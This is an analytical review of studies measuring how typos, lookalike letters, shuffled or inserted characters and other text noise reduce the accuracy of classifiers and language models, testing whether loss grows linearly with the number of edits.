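We can conclude little from the last row, because both tasks end close to chance, where accuracy has almost no room left to fall. But the slope has already dropped by more than half in the middle row, while both scores are still far above chance. Plotted against p, tagging accuracy falls by 7.6, 11.5 and 9.6 points per additional 10% of words selected, with no sign of a steep start. Plotted against the number of edits, the scale the linear claim uses, the same scores fall steeply and then level off.

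### Different kinds at a similar amount

To test whether the kind of edit matters, it helps to find cases in which different kinds made about the same number of edits. The lowest noise level offers such a case. For a five-letter word at p = 0.2, the expected number of edits is:

- 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for truncation, which deletes one letter
- 0.2 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.16 for symbol insertion, with four gaps to fill
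- 0.2 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.20 for visual noise, with five letters to replace

These are estimates based on the rules in the paper, because the appendix lists scores but no edit distances. They assume that every word has five letters, that the program alters the planned share of words, that its code follows the paper's rules, and that replacing a letter with a lookalike counts as one edit.

| Kind of noise | Estimated edits per word | Estimated share of words damaged | Inference: points lost | Tagging: points lost |
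|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.20 | 20% | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| Symbol insertion | 0.16 | 12% | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| Visual | 0.20 | 13% | 37.3 | 16.1 |

In inference, visual noise reduced accuracy about three and a half times as much as truncation did for the same estimated number of edits. It also damaged fewer words, because about a third of the words it selected would have no letters replaced while others would have several, so the larger drop in accuracy can't be due to damaging more words.

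The difference would disappear only if the estimate were badly wrong. If every edit did equal harm, visual noise would have needed about 0.7 edits per word, not 0.2, to cause the loss it did. Comparing different noise levels also suggests that visual noise does more harm per edit. Truncation at p = 0.8 makes about 0.8 edits per word, four times as many as visual noise at p = 0.2, but it lowered inference accuracy by only 18.4 points, about half as much as visual noise did.

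In tagging, the gap is smaller. Visual noise and inserted symbols lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount, about twice as much as truncation did. So the relative harm of two kinds of noise can change with the task, and a single count of edits doesn't reflect that.

Shuffled letters are another exception to the linear claim. Full shuffling usually makes more edits than inner shuffling because it also moves the first and last letters. At p = 0.2, full shuffling hurt tagging more, as the claim implies, but it hurt inference less, lowering the score by 20.1 points compared with 22.7 for inner shuffling.

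### How a pooled plot can look straight

The combined plot might show a linear trend even if the separate curves bend and some kinds of edits do more harm than others, because the most harmful kinds also made the most edits. At p = 0.8, the same estimation method gives 3.2 edits per five-letter word for visual noise and 2.6 for inserted symbols, but only 0.8 for truncation. The harmful kinds therefore extend much further right on the plot than the mild ones.

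A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one kind of noise makes one or two edits per ten words and always leaves a relative score of 0.9, while another makes seven or eight edits and always leaves a score of 0.3. Within each kind, an extra edit does not lower the score. Yet the four points lie close to a falling line, with a correlation of about −0.99 between edits and score. Someone who saw only the combined plot would conclude that the number of edits determined the loss.

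The chance level also obscures the shape of the accuracy curve. Visual noise had already reduced inference accuracy to 35.26% at p = 0.5. At p = 0.8 it made about two and a half times as many edits, but accuracy fell by less than one more point because it was already close to chance. Each task levels off at a different relative score, so combining the tasks in one plot blurs where the curves bend. Phonetic noise adds points with few edits and small losses. Those points would lie near almost any curve that starts at the clean score, so they provide little evidence that the relationship is linear.

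The scores support the weaker claim that the amount of noise matters a great deal. In both the inference and tagging tests, accuracy fell each time p increased, whatever the kind of noise. In inference, inserted symbols were the fifth most harmful kind at p = 0.2, but at p = 0.8, with sixteen times as many insertions, they were second and almost level with visual noise. An attacker who has settled on one kind of alteration would usually gain by making more of it. But the scores give no reason to think that the choice of alteration matters less than the amount.

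### Why lookalikes and inserted symbols did so much harm

Eger and Benz attribute the success of visual noise and inserted symbols to more than the number of characters changed, noting that both were effective even at the lowest level. They suggest that these kinds of noise introduce characters missing from RoBERTa's vocabulary and make it split the text into more tokens. The longer input may then exceed the model's limit, so the end of the text is cut off.

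The suggestion about unknown characters needs correcting, because RoBERTa can represent any character without a token for "unknown". Liu and colleagues gave it a vocabulary of about 50,000 units built from bytes, the small blocks of data that computers use to store text. An unusual lookalike still reaches the model, but probably as one or more byte tokens that rarely appeared inside English words during training. The harm would then come from these unfamiliar tokens, which depend on the character the noise introduces.

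RoBERTa's limit on input length can't explain much of the loss in inference. Liu and colleagues trained the model on inputs of up to 512 tokens. A pair of sentences with 25 words in total has about 150 characters. The characters used for visual noise take at most three bytes each, so even at one token per byte, the pair would have only about 450 tokens. Unless Eger and Benz set a lower limit, RoBERTa would have received the whole pair. Truncation could matter more for long online comments.

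If the tokens cause most of the harm, a model without subword tokens should react differently to lookalike characters. In *Language Modelling with Pixels*, Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022) did find that a model that reads text as an image withstood them far better than BERT.

### What training on noise reveals

Eger and Benz also fine-tuned RoBERTa on noisy text to see whether this made it more robust. They trained it on the same kind of noise as in the test, on a mixture of all the other kinds, or on a single different kind. The table gives the average gain in relative score, in percentage points.

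| Noise in the training text | Tagging | Inference | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| All other kinds | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One different kind | 1 | 3 | 7 |

In tagging, training on the same kind of noise as in the test brought four times the gain of training on all the other kinds together. In inference, it brought twice the gain. If only the number of edits mattered, the gains should have been about equal. A developer who doesn't know which noise to expect would have to rely on the smaller gains from training on other kinds.

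The gap looks narrower for toxic comments, partly because the extra training improved the classifier overall. After training on the other kinds of noise, its AUROC on clean comments rose from 0.93 to 0.96 or 0.97. That alone adds three or four points to the relative score, so not all of the nine-point gain reflects better resistance to noise.

The separate results show that a tagger can learn to handle one kind of alteration without improving on another. Training on inserted symbols raised a tagger's accuracy from 18.15% to 80.96% on text with inserted symbols at p = 0.8. On text with visual noise at the same level, that tagger scored 22.19%, compared with 22.44% for the tagger trained on clean text. Its accuracy differed this much between the two test sets even though, by the estimate above, they contained roughly similar numbers of edits (2.6 and 3.2 per five-letter word).

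Some kinds of noise are related closely enough that training on one helps with another. Training on natural typos raised tagging accuracy on inserted symbols at p = 0.8 from 18.15% to 47.71%, although the model had seen no such symbols in its noisy training text. Eger and Benz sort the kinds into three groups by how well training carries over. The first contains inserted symbols, truncation, vowel removal, visual noise and both kinds of typos, the second contains the two shuffles, and the third contains only phonetic noise. Training on one group could lower accuracy on another. A tagger trained on fully shuffled words scored 39.12% on inserted symbols at p = 0.5, nearly eight points below the tagger trained on clean text.

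These results come from models trained on noisy text, so they don't directly refute a linear trend for the original RoBERTa. They do show that the accuracy lost per edit depends on how closely the noise matches the training text. If a classifier had trained on inserted symbols but not on lookalike letters, a developer who measured the loss per edit with inserted symbols would badly underestimate the harm from lookalike letters.

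## Experiments that raise the amount of random noise step by step

Eger and Benz tested one language model at three noise levels. Other researchers have tested many more programs, from word-based classifiers in 2007 to language models in 2026, by keeping the kind of noise the same and raising the amount. Some of the degradation curves are nearly straight, but others start with a plateau or a steep fall.

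### A plateau in news articles

Accuracy stayed level over the widest range of noise in *How Much Noise in Text is too Much* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2007). The researchers trained classifiers on clean Reuters news articles to sort them by topic, then misspelt a growing share of the words in the test articles. Their program picked words at random and made one error in each, by inserting, deleting, replacing or doubling a letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters.

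One of the classifiers was a support vector machine, which for text typically gives each word a weight for each topic and adds up the weights of the words in an article. A misspelling that never occurred in the training articles has no weight, so it adds nothing to the total. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent, first after training on clean articles and then after training on articles that contained misspellings too.

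| Test words misspelt | 10 topics, clean training | 10 topics, noisy training | 90 topics, clean training | 90 topics, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| 40% | 85.1 | 86.4 | 82.9 | 82.5 |
| 70% | 81.4 | 84.8 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 39.3 | 83.5 | 38.3 | 75.9 |

With ten topics and a classifier trained on clean text, misspelling 40% of the words lowered accuracy by about one point. Raising the share of misspelled words from 70% to 100% lowered accuracy by 42 points, to 39.3%. That may be little better than always choosing the largest topic, because the topics differ greatly in size. The published results include no noise levels between 70% and 100%, so the steep drop could begin anywhere in that range.

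Agarwal and colleagues attribute the plateau to the many words in a text that indicate its topic. A report on the grain market is likely to mention wheat several times, and the noise usually leaves some of these mentions unchanged. To check this, they ranked words by how informative each one was about the topic. "Wheat", "trade" and "tonnes" were still in the top ten when 40% of the training text was misspelt. At 100%, the top ten contained only garbled short words such as "teh" and "cst".

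Those garbled words also explain why training on noisy text worked so well. Short words have only a few possible misspellings, so the same ones appear in both the training and the test articles. The classifier can learn that "cst", a misspelling of the abbreviation "cts", indicates a certain topic. With ten topics, this kept accuracy at 83.5% even at full noise. The drop at the end of the first curve therefore depends on the training text as well as the amount of noise.

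The true share of misspelt words was probably lower than the nominal one. Agarwal and colleagues print the same 28-word sentence at each noise level. Only 5 of its words differ from the original at 40%, 15 at 70% and 20 at 100%. Most of the unchanged words at 100% are very short, such as "is" and "of". If the rest of the collection was similar, the plateau ended at a lower share of altered words than the noise level listed in the table.

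Speech recognition errors gave a similar result. The researchers used a speech recogniser to produce versions of 200 of the articles, 20 from each of the ten topics. The word error rate was 67%, yet accuracy fell only slightly. In the sample sentence, the recogniser changed "Japan's" to "chip warns" but kept "profitable bank" and "merger", which are probably more useful for identifying the topic.

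The curves for posts from online discussion groups had the same general shape but lower accuracy. The researchers also classified call-centre texts that were already messy. Summaries that staff had typed in a hurry seemed to be the noisiest, but the support vector machine sorted them into seven categories with 88.3% accuracy. Its accuracy on customers' written feedback was only 48% to 59%. The feedback categories overlapped so much that experts who relabelled 200 comments a week later chose different labels in 35% of cases. A difference in accuracy between two collections is therefore weak evidence of how much noise each contains.

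### A steep but nearly straight fall in translation

Machine translation is much more fragile. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) altered a growing share of the words in German talks and had two programs translate them into English. They plotted separate curves for scrambled words, swapped letters and human errors. Translation quality fell steeply even at low levels of noise.

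The measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. One of the programs, Nematus, scored 34.2 on clean text and 3.4 when two letters were swapped in every word of four or more letters. It scored 10.7 on text with human errors, although the researchers had recorded errors for only about 40% of the German words.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, give figures for the points in between. They also used human errors, but with a different translation model. They found that at a nominal rate of 100%, only 39% of the German words actually changed. The last column shows the scores of a model they trained with random insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps in 40% of the words.

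| German words altered | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The model trained on clean text loses 6.0, 6.6 and then 5.2 points with each further 10% of words altered, so its curve is steep but close to straight. The French curve flattens more, with the loss per 10% falling from 6.8 points at first to 4.7 at the end. Training on noisy text reduces the loss for German to between 2.2 and 2.7 points per 10%, and the curve stays nearly straight.

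These results don't apply directly to classification. A translator has to render every word, so each unreadable word lowers the score, and we would expect a roughly proportional loss. A classifier gives one label to a whole text and can ignore most of its words. BLEU may also exaggerate the damage, because one wrong word keeps every sequence that contains it from matching the reference translation.

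### The first typo in a short text

A few changes can affect a large share of a short text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, by Moradi and Samwald, tested four language models trained on clean text, including RoBERTa, on texts with at most one, two, three or four changes each. In one task the models sorted questions such as "Who was the first governor of Alaska?" by the type of answer required, and in another they rated film reviews. The table shows how many points RoBERTa lost, averaged over several kinds of change.

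| Maximum changes per text | Question type, character changes | Film reviews, character changes | Question type, word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 | 18.4 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 21.9 | 13.3 |

A single character change lowered accuracy in question classification by 17 points, and the next three together lowered it by less than two more. The other models and tasks show the same pattern. ELMo, which builds its representation of each word from characters, lost only 8.8 points at the first change to a question, but its loss also levelled off, reaching 11.8 points at four changes.

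RoBERTa's score on the questions fell from 93.1 to 76.0 with one random change, but by only another 0.8 points with a second. If the second change were as likely as the first to spoil a correct answer, the score would have fallen by about another 14 points. Some texts may be fragile and others almost immune, but the recipe may also be responsible for the difference. The setting was a maximum, so the actual number of changes may have risen more slowly than the setting did. The results are therefore good evidence that one typo can do a lot of harm, but weak evidence about the effect of a second or third.

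Loss of meaning explains little of the drop in accuracy. Moradi and Samwald showed 20 people a sample of texts with character changes and mild word changes, such as a repeated word or a different verb tense. The participants judged 94% of the texts to be understandable and to have kept their meaning.

### Gentler slopes in newer language models

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, tested 12 openly available language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions and left the answer choices unchanged. The table shows the average of the 12 models' published scores on MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge with four options per question.

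| Question words altered | Typos | Removed letters | Doubled letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.4 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| 10% | 57.8 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| 30% | 55.5 | 56.2 | 57.7 |
| 50% | 53.3 | 54.1 | 56.7 |

Accuracy falls slightly more over the first tenth of the words altered than over each later tenth, and beyond that point all three curves are almost perfectly straight. But the models still had about 82% of their margin over chance when half of the question's words contained typos, so the test covers only the top part of each curve. A gentle bend would look much like a straight line over such a short range.

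Two other results in the same study are easy to misread. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Kodavali and Singh found no clear trend and suggested that the difficulty of the questions outweighed the effect of the typos. A simpler explanation is that most of the models scored between 24% and 34% on clean questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model Gemma 2 2B scored 7.35% on clean questions and 22.17% with typos in a tenth of the words. Noise is very unlikely to triple a score, so the clean result is probably faulty. As the noise increased further, the model's score fell to 21.87% and then 20.75%.

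*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, covers 18 models and 12 languages, with typo rates of up to 70%. The rate is the number of typos as a percentage of the word count. The typo generator imitates slips on each language's keyboard. It leaves numbers unchanged, so damaged numbers can't explain the worse results in mathematics.

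Averaged over languages, accuracy held up much better on inference than on mathematics. The Qwen models' accuracy on inference hardly changed at 10% noise, and the OLMo models, which were trained mostly on English, lost less than ten points even at 70%. On school mathematics, Qwen's accuracy fell from around 40% on clean text to around 27% at the highest noise level.

The paper gives exact scores for one model, Gemma 3 4B, in four languages. The table compares the paper's keyboard typos with errors from Wikipedia's edit history.

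| Task and source of errors | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, keyboard | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 |
| Inference, Wikipedia | 57.7 | 50.2 | 38.8 |
| Reading comprehension, keyboard | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Reading comprehension, Wikipedia | 73.1 | 63.6 | 52.7 |
| School mathematics, keyboard | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |
| School mathematics, Wikipedia | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |

With keyboard typos, inference accuracy falls in a straight line as the noise rises from 10% to 70%, while accuracy on reading comprehension and mathematics levels off. With Wikipedia errors, accuracy doesn't level off on any of the three tasks, and on inference it falls faster at the higher noise levels. The generator can put a second typo into a word that already has one, so the number of damaged words grows more slowly than the number of typos. That could explain part of the levelling off, but inference accuracy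 doesn't level off with the same typo generator. Some of the Wikipedia errors change a word's meaning, which may have made some of the original answers wrong.

Accuracy also declines steadily in Korean, where a typist builds each syllable from several letters and one wrong key can produce a different valid syllable. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, altered between 5% and 25% of the syllables in 35,030 exam questions, in steps of five percentage points. The accuracy of all four models in their main test fell as the noise increased, by up to ten points. Deleting spaces, however, had almost no effect at any level.

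### Steeper slopes in mathematics and a gap at the top

Accuracy fell much more steeply in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, who altered one letter in each selected word. They gave four models with seven to nine billion parameters the same kind of school mathematics problems. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Words altered | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.6 | 68.6 |
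| 5% | 61.9 | 54.9 |
| 10% | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| 30% | 19.1 | 11.2 |

Keyboard errors lower accuracy by about 13 points per 10% of words altered at first, and by 18 points later. Swaps lower it by 27 points per 10% at first, and by 17 later. Accuracy can fall almost to 0% because the answers are numbers that the model has to work out, so guesses are rarely right.

The same study included GPT-5.4, a commercial model that OpenAI released in 2026, but compared it with the others at only one noise level. Keyboard errors in a tenth of the words lowered its average accuracy over four tasks from 90.8% to 81.5%. When the model reasoned at length before answering, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. There seems to be no published degradation curve for the strongest models of late 2026. Results at one noise level can show that such a model is still vulnerable, but not whether its losses grow in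 proportion to the noise.

Some recent tests use several noise levels but are too small, or find too little loss, to show how accuracy falls as noise increases. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Gemma 3 27B lost less accuracy at the high level of keyboard typos than at the low one. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a typo into every fourth, third or second word of legal exam questions. Accuracy fell overall, but some of the three models didn't get worse at every step. When a model loses only a point or two, the choice of questions and the random placement of typos can easily make accuracy higher at the noisier of two levels.

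### What the straighter curves have in common

The next table compares the main curves by points lost per additional 10% of words, using the nominal rate except for translation. The first and last stretches are the lowest and highest ranges each study measured.

| Test | First stretch | Points lost per 10% | Last stretch | Points lost per 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 10 classes, clean training | 0–40% | 0.3 | 70–100% | 14.0 |
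| MMLU, typos | 0–10% | 1.6 | 30–50% | 1.1 |
| Inference, keyboard typos | 10–40% | 2.2 | 40–70% | 2.0 |
| Reading comprehension, keyboard typos | 10–40% | 3.9 | 40–70% | 1.0 |
| School mathematics, neighbouring key | 0–5% | 13.4 | 10–30% | 18.3 |
| School mathematics, swapped letters | 0–5% | 27.4 | 10–30% | 16.6 |
| German translation, clean training | 0–2.4% | 6.0 | 9.7–39.4% | 5.2 |

The results for MMLU, inference and translation come closest to a straight line, but none of them covers the whole range from clean text to complete corruption. The inference results don't include a score on clean text, so the curve could start steeply, as it does in Eger and Benz's inference test with human typos. The curve for news articles bends most sharply. It is almost flat up to 40%, and nearly all of the loss comes after 70%, so a test that stopped at 40% would have missed the drop.

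The task affects the curve partly through its chance level, which is the accuracy expected from guessing evenly among the options. The table illustrates this with Zhu and colleagues' scores for keyboard errors in 10% of words, averaged over their four smaller models.

| Task | Chance | Clean | 10% altered | Points lost | Share of margin over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 50% | 85.9 | 76.7 | 9.2 | 26% |
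| Everyday physics, two options | 50% | 79.6 | 63.3 | 16.3 | 55% |
| Continuing a description, four options | 25% | 61.6 | 48.0 | 13.6 | 37% |
| School mathematics, free answer | 0% | 68.6 | 55.7 | 12.9 | 19% |

Mathematics lost the smallest share of its margin over guessing at this level, although Zhu and colleagues call it the most vulnerable task. It lost the most percentage points only at higher noise levels, where accuracy on the other tasks was already close to guessing and could not fall much further. With 30% of words altered, average accuracy over all four tasks was below 40%, compared with about 31% for guessing.

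The same correction for chance changes the comparison between inference and mathematics in Zhao, Liu and colleagues' study. As keyboard typos rose from 10% to 70%, Gemma 3 4B lost 12.6 points on inference and 15.0 on mathematics. Those losses are 56% of its margin over chance on inference and 28% on mathematics. With Wikipedia errors, the shares are 78% for inference and 69% for mathematics. Inference therefore appears more robust at least partly because a guess is right one time in three.

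Text length also seems to matter, but the evidence is indirect. The plateau occurred with news articles that repeat the words that reveal their category, and the steepest initial drops occurred with single questions and short reviews. In the table above, the share of the margin lost was about half as large for questions about a passage as for the physics questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the loss depends on whether a model can recover the damaged information from elsewhere in the prompt, which is more likely when the prompt includes a passage. But these tests differ in much more than length, and none of the studies varied only text length within one task, which would directly test whether extra clues slow the initial fall in accuracy.

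Larger models often lose less, but not always. In Zhao, Liu and colleagues' study, 10% typos lowered the average scores of the small, medium and large Gemma models by 9.9%, 5.7% and 3.7%. The corresponding drops for Qwen were 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. Lee and Lee found that swapping letters within a syllable hurt a model with 7.8 billion parameters more than one from the same family with 2.4 billion.

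Kodavali and Singh found no clear relation between model size and robustness, but their conclusion depends partly on how robustness is measured. With typos in half of the question's words, the largest model, Phi-4, lost 6.8 points on MMLU and the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, lost 5.5. Phi-4 started much higher, so it lost only 13% of its margin over chance, compared with 26% for Llama. After the first tenth of the words are altered, the accuracy of both models falls at a fairly steady rate. Size may therefore affect how fast accuracy falls more than it affects the shape of the curve, although two models are too few to establish this.

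Differences between models of the same size can be just as large. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting short user requests by purpose, with typos added at one fixed level. Among the models that did reasonably well on clean text, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 26 points. The most accurate model on clean text, Qwen2 7B, lost almost nine times as much accuracy as its successor, Qwen2.5 7B. The test used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

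### One model, several slopes

The rate at which accuracy falls differs between these studies, even for the same model. With typos in 10% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 1.8 points on MMLU in Kodavali and Singh's test. In Zhu and colleagues' test, with keyboard errors at the same nominal rate, it lost 11.1 points on questions about a passage and 17.2 on everyday physics. The tests used different tasks and different methods of adding noise, and they allowed noise in different parts of the prompt. The published figures don't separate the effects of these differences.

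The same nominal noise rate can lower accuracy by different amounts, even on the same task. In Zhu and colleagues' main test, keyboard errors at 10% lowered this model's accuracy on school mathematics from 69.8% to 51.8%. In their controlled comparison of noise and prompt length, which used 500 problems from the same collection and the same nominal rate, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 64.2%. Sampling alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the two set-ups probably differed in some way that the nominal rate doesn't capture.

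Raising the noise rate also damages more words, breaks more tokens and makes an edit more likely to hit the word that decides the answer. A linear drop in accuracy doesn't show which of these causes the loss, or whether the same number of edits of a different kind would cause as much. The curve also averages over texts that may behave very differently. Accuracy could fall by ten percentage points because noise made every text slightly harder to classify, or because one text in ten lost its only decisive word.

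## Experiments that change the kind of noise

Eger and Benz concluded that the number of altered characters matters more than the kind of alteration. Testing this requires comparing texts that have the same number of edits but different kinds. Few experiments match these numbers exactly, but several come close enough to be useful.

### Three kinds of noise, one loss

Heigold and colleagues trained a part-of-speech tagger, which read each word letter by letter, on clean English text. They then tested it on text with letters flipped at 10% of positions, neighbouring letters swapped at 10% of positions, or every word scrambled. Its accuracy was around 95% on clean text and around 80% under each kind of noise, so the kind of noise seemed to make little difference.

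But the three kinds of noise did not alter the text by equal amounts. In a five-letter word, flips at this rate make about 0.5 edits on average and swaps make at most 0.8. Scrambling makes about 1.7, because three different inner letters have six possible orders, and five of them are two edits from the original. So scrambling made roughly three times as many edits as flipping but did the same harm. A scrambled word still has all its letters and keeps the last one in place, which may help a tagger recognise endings. On this reading, the result counts against the claim that only the amount of alteration matters, although the published accuracies are approximate.

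The kind of noise had a clearer effect when Heigold and colleagues trained taggers on noisy text. Training on the same noise as in the test brought accuracy back above 90%. Training on swaps raised accuracy on scrambled words by about 10%, but slightly lowered it on flipped letters. The amount of noise in training mattered less. On German text, taggers trained with 10%, 20% or 30% of letters flipped performed similarly. The researchers concluded that a difference between training and test in the type of error can hurt accuracy more than a difference in the amount.

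The two results are compatible because they concern taggers with different training. A tagger trained only on clean text has not learned to undo any kind of damage, so it has to rely on the neighbouring words and whatever remains of the damaged one. Training on swaps probably teaches a tagger to pay less attention to the order of letters. That still helps when swaps become more frequent, but it can't recover a letter that a flip has replaced. Most real classifiers fall between these cases, since their training text contains some kinds of noise and not others.

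### The same number of insertions, very different scores

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, controlled the number of edits exactly by inserting one, two or three characters after every character of a problem. They wanted to stop people from cheating in online exams by pasting the questions into a language model. Most of the inserted characters were variation selectors, which are 256 Unicode characters that are invisible on the screen. One insertion per character gives an edit distance equal to the length of the original text, far more than typing errors would cause.

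The researchers tested programming and school mathematics, not classification. On the mathematics problems, adding one invisible character after each visible one lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy only from 94.4% to 88.5%, but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 93.6% to 10.0%.

The next table shows how much Qwen3-30B's score varied when the average number of insertions stayed at one per character. In thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it answers.

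| Text given to the model | Accuracy (%), normal mode | Accuracy (%), thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Clean problem | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| One invisible character after each visible one | 43.4 | 57.5 |
| Zero, one or two, chosen at random | 25.8 | 45.7 |
| One, with a long irrelevant introduction that also contains noise | 5.2 | 22.3 |
| One, with an instruction to remove the noise first | 66.0 | 72.8 |

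In normal mode, randomising the number of insertions lowered accuracy by 18 points, even though the average number of insertions stayed the same, assuming the three possible numbers were equally likely. At an average of two insertions, randomising made no such difference, but accuracy was already near 5%.

The irrelevant introduction did even more harm, lowering accuracy on noisy text from 43.4% to 5.2%, although the number of edits per character was unchanged. Without noise, it lowered accuracy by only about one point. The instruction recovered 23 points, although all the inserted characters remained in the text. Adding a worked example of the cleaning step raised accuracy further, to 78.8%.

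The variety of the inserted characters also mattered. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when Zhuo and colleagues used a single variation selector throughout, but only 2.2% when they drew from all 256. They don't state how many insertions were used for either score. The 2.2% matches the model's score for three insertions in thinking mode, although the plot of these results is labelled as normal mode, where the score was 2.6%.

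If the 67.1% also comes from three insertions, variety alone worsened the model's result by about 65 points. If it comes from one insertion, the proper comparison is with 43.4% or 57.5%, and variety worsened the result by 10 to 24 points. The kind of insertion matters in both cases, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that more varied noise makes the pattern harder to recognise and ignore.

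Visible characters usually lowered accuracy more than invisible ones. Asterisks alone had about as much effect as the full set of 256 selectors. In mathematics problems, this may be partly because an asterisk can also mean multiplication.

In the strangest result, inserting one "A" after each character reduced accuracy to 3.2%, but inserting two reduced it less. The researchers found that the tokeniser often merged a single inserted "A" with a neighbouring letter into one token, so the model no longer received the original letter separately. When they forced the tokeniser to give every character its own token, the anomaly disappeared. The text and its edit distance had not changed, so the difference came entirely from how the tokeniser divided the text.

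### How the damage reaches the model

These results suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on how an edit changes the tokens, which is only loosely related to edit distance. In an example from Heigold and colleagues, the tokeniser kept "used" whole but split the scrambled "uesd" into "u", "es" and "d", so two edits added two tokens. It split "purchase" into "purcha" and "se", and the scrambled "pchasure" into "p", "cha" and "sure". Those four edits added only one token, but they also introduced "sure", which has a meaning of its own.

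To test whether breaking words into more tokens causes the harm, Zhuo and colleagues left the problems unaltered and gave every character its own token.

| Model | Usual tokens | One token per character | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 69.6 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 | 26.7 |
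| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 | 34.9 |

Fragmentation greatly reduces the accuracy of small models but has little effect on large ones. Llama 3.1 70B lost 5 points when every character was a separate token and 84 points when each was also followed by an invisible character. Most of the 84-point loss must therefore come from the inserted tokens. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that damage to the original tokens predicted errors better than the number of tokens did.

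The content of the tokens seems to matter more than their number. A large model can recover "the" from the tokens "t", "h" and "e" because the letters are all present and in order. It has more trouble when unfamiliar tokens separate the letters or when a letter is merged into a token with other characters. The loss of accuracy also depends on what the model does with the damaged text, since an instruction to clean the text helped without changing the tokens of the problem.

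### Models that read text as images

If tokens cause much of the harm, a model without them should respond differently to the same edits. Rust and colleagues built such a model, PIXEL, which turns text into a strip of small square images. It is trained like BERT, but it fills in hidden parts of the image instead of hidden words. A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" give it almost the same input.

Rust and colleagues tested PIXEL and BERT on Eger and Benz's kinds of noise, but took the lookalike letters from a standard list of easily confused characters. Most kinds of noise had little effect on either model's tagging accuracy, but lookalikes reduced BERT's to 38%, while PIXEL's stayed above 92%. The two models were nearly equal on clean English, averaging 96.7% for PIXEL and 97.2% for BERT, so PIXEL's advantage came from how it handled the lookalikes.

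BERT failed even though the researchers had also fine-tuned it on text containing lookalikes, probably because it replaces text it can't represent with a token for "unknown". Different words can then become identical, and more training can't teach BERT to distinguish them.

Results on clean text in other scripts support this explanation. BERT turned 93.6% of Coptic words into the unknown token and, after training on Coptic, tagged only 26.5% of words correctly, while PIXEL tagged 96.0% correctly. RoBERTa has no unknown token, so the 38% figure may overstate how much lookalikes harm models of its type. The noise results also come from a single training run of each model.

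In natural language inference, noise lowered the accuracy of both models, though PIXEL's usually fell less. PIXEL reads text as images instead of tokens, but a damaged word can still be hard to read in an image.

Newer image-based models can also write text. In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) compared theirs with mGPT-2, a token-based model trained on the same eight languages. They replaced a growing share of letters with lookalikes in bAbI, a set of very short stories with questions such as "Where is Sandra?" The models had to write the answer, so this isn't strictly classification.

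| Letters replaced | mGPT-2, 124 million parameters | MIXAR, 116 million | MIXAR, 477 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 16.6 | 34.6 |
| 5% | 24.2 | 15.0 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 14.0 | 13.2 | 18.6 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

With 10% of the letters replaced, the token-based mGPT-2 kept 37% of its clean score and the MIXAR model of similar size kept 80%. mGPT-2's score then leveled off, while the small MIXAR model's score fell at a fairly steady rate throughout, though it started so low that it could not fall far. The larger MIXAR model started much higher and lost about two thirds of its score once 20% of the letters were replaced, so reading text as images gives only partial protection.

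MIXAR is sensitive to changes of font, which edit distance can't measure because they leave the text itself unedited. Hu and colleagues trained it on text in one main font, and its performance fell sharply on a font it had never seen. PIXEL did better after fine-tuning on a new font, but its accuracy in classifying film reviews still fell from 89.6% to 72.9% when the font replaced each letter with a picture of an object or animal. For image-based models too, the loss depends on how much the input differs from what the model has learned to read.

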